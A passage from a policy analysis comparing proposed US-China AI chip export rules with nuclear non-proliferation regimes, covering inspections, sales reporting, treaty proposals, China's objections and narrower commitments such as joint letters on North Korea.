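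Unlike location checks, inspectors could look at a data centre's customer records and see whether the chips in its racks match the sales. The Chip Security Act would accept "periodic" audits. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that an operator could move chips before a scheduled visit, and that nuclear inspectors avoid this by arriving unannounced or at short notice. Outsiders could not easily find a hidden cluster from its electricity use, because the 750 H200s that make up 12 million points draw about half a megawatt, far less than a large data centre. An inspector would depend on what the operator declared, as IAEA inspectors did in Iraq before 1991.

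No international body has the right to carry out such inspections. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can ask buyers to accept visits as a condition of a licence, but only for goods subject to American export controls, and the visits need the host government's cooperation.

Sales reporting would be the easiest measure to start. Katten notes that suppliers using the American exemption for US companies in five high-risk countries must already report their shipments monthly. If both governments published their yearly chip exports by country, others could compare the totals with buyers' own figures, such as those Malaysia plans to collect. This would reveal large discrepancies but nothing about rented computing, and neither side has an obvious reason to reveal its customers first.

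### Proposals that copy the nuclear rules

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2025) goes further than a list and proposes a "Secure Chips Agreement" modeled on the Zangger Committee and the NSG. Its members would export large quantities of the most advanced chips only to states that a new international AI agency had found to be complying with its safeguards.

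The best argument for joint export rules is that they would offer buyers something in return. Countries accepted nuclear inspectors partly because they got reactors and fuel, and today most countries that want advanced chips can get them only from a few companies. The 2025 draft treaty makes this incentive stronger, since members could continue to make and own chips under monitoring, while non-members could lose even the right to rent them. It also has provisions for a member that builds its own chip industry and then leaves, much as North Korea left the NPT.

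*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares AI chips to nuclear material. Both are hard to make, and more computing produces a more capable AI system, much as more fissile material can produce a larger explosion. Governments can track chips because they are physical objects.

The comparison is weakest on how much plutonium or computing a country needs. The amount of plutonium in a simple bomb depends on physics and has not changed much since 1974, but the computing needed for an AI system of a given ability keeps falling as developers find better methods. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that this makes non-proliferation hard to enforce, and that governments should put their effort into resisting attacks. A supporter of controls can reply that the most capable systems still need the most chips, so export rules could delay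 other countries even if they could not stop them. This reply is fair, but a delay of a few years is less than the nuclear suppliers hoped for.

Chips also have far more ordinary uses than enrichment or reprocessing technology. Almost all countries run their economies without either, whereas hospitals, banks and universities all want AI computing. Developing countries already saw the nuclear suppliers as a cartel, and they would have more reason to object if the same few governments set terms for chips.

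### China as the target

Chinese officials make a similar complaint on their own country's behalf. In its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, the Chinese government opposed exclusive groups that obstruct other countries' AI development and unilateral measures that disrupt the supply of AI technology. In 2021 it sponsored a UN General Assembly resolution on peaceful uses of technology because it was concerned that export controls were holding back developing countries. To them, an American offer of common rules looks like an invitation to help run a system built to contain China. The November rule adds to this suspicion because it counts computing only when the customer comes from China or another embargoed country.

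The Soviet Union was in much the same position in 1974 as China is now, and as far as the records show, it never asked for the CoCom embargo to end before it would agree to nuclear export rules. Those rules covered what other countries bought, and Moscow stood to gain from them.

The Soviet precedent shows that a country can, in principle, agree on export rules with rivals that restrict exports to it, but China has more at stake. CoCom did not threaten the Soviet nuclear industry, whereas American controls are a large part of why Huawei cannot make more or faster chips. China would be agreeing to limit its chip exports while the United States was holding back Chinese chip production.

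The United States would also have to withdraw its warning against using Huawei's Ascend chips. A common list would set conditions under which Huawei could properly sell abroad, and the United States could hardly sign one while telling the same customers not to buy. It never had to make this kind of concession to the Soviet Union.

The United States could offer China better access to technology in return, as it did in 1997, when the prospect of American reactors helped bring China into the Zangger Committee. Offering H200 chips would not work, because Beijing has already turned most of them away. More advanced chips or chip-making machines might, but Congress was about to restrict both in December 2026. The AI Overwatch Act would bar sales to China of chips at the level of Nvidia's Blackwell for at least 18 months. The Match Act would force allies to stop selling chip-making equipment to China,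 according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). Eastland reports that the final text starts with negotiations with the allies and lets companies service machines already in China with American permission. Both measures are in the same defence bill as the Chip Security Act, so the bill would create the best tool for checking chips but remove much of what Washington could offer for Chinese cooperation.

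### Narrower promises

The two governments could begin with buyers that neither wants to supply, of which North Korea is the clearest case. In December 2017 the UN Security Council, with American and Chinese votes, banned sales to the country of all goods in two customs categories that include computers and chips. Both governments are therefore already bound, as the United States and the Soviet Union were by Article III.2 when they adopted the trigger list. They could send the UN identical letters on the same day declaring that the ban also covers rented computing and that companies must check who their cloud customers are. The letters could also cover armed groups on the Security Council's terrorism sanctions list.

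The United States and China could not agree to restrict many countries. American exporters who apply to sell H200s to China must name any remote users from Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela. China would not accept sanctions on most of these places. The UN restored its sanctions on Iran in September 2025, but China disputes that they are valid.

| Step | Cost to each side | How the rival could check | Main obstacle |
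|---|---|---|---|
| Full list with inspections | Control over its own terms for most foreign sales | Location checks and visits | No inspectorate, and no agreed definition of misuse |
| Common list that each government enforces itself | The same | Mostly through intelligence and leaks | Washington would have to accept Huawei's exports |
| Yearly totals of chip exports by country | Some commercial secrecy | Buyers' import figures | Each would be showing a rival where its customers are |
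| Letters on North Korea and armed groups | Very little | After a breach, if at all | Modest effect on the danger |

In the worked example, neither side has much reason to break a promise about North Korea, because undercutting the other would gain it very little and both recognise the harm. The promise would not stop determined buyers, who would use front companies, as Pakistan and Hempel did. The letters would matter mainly because each government would have publicly accepted that renting out computing can be an export and that sellers must know their customers. A longer list would first need agreement on both points.

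The planned channel for AI incidents could make the letters more useful. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the channel would work only if both governments required their companies to report serious incidents and agreed on when to notify each other. If officials traced an attack to rented chips in a third country, they could use the channel to ask the rival government to have its supplier cut off the customer. The 1974 letters contained no procedure for such a request.
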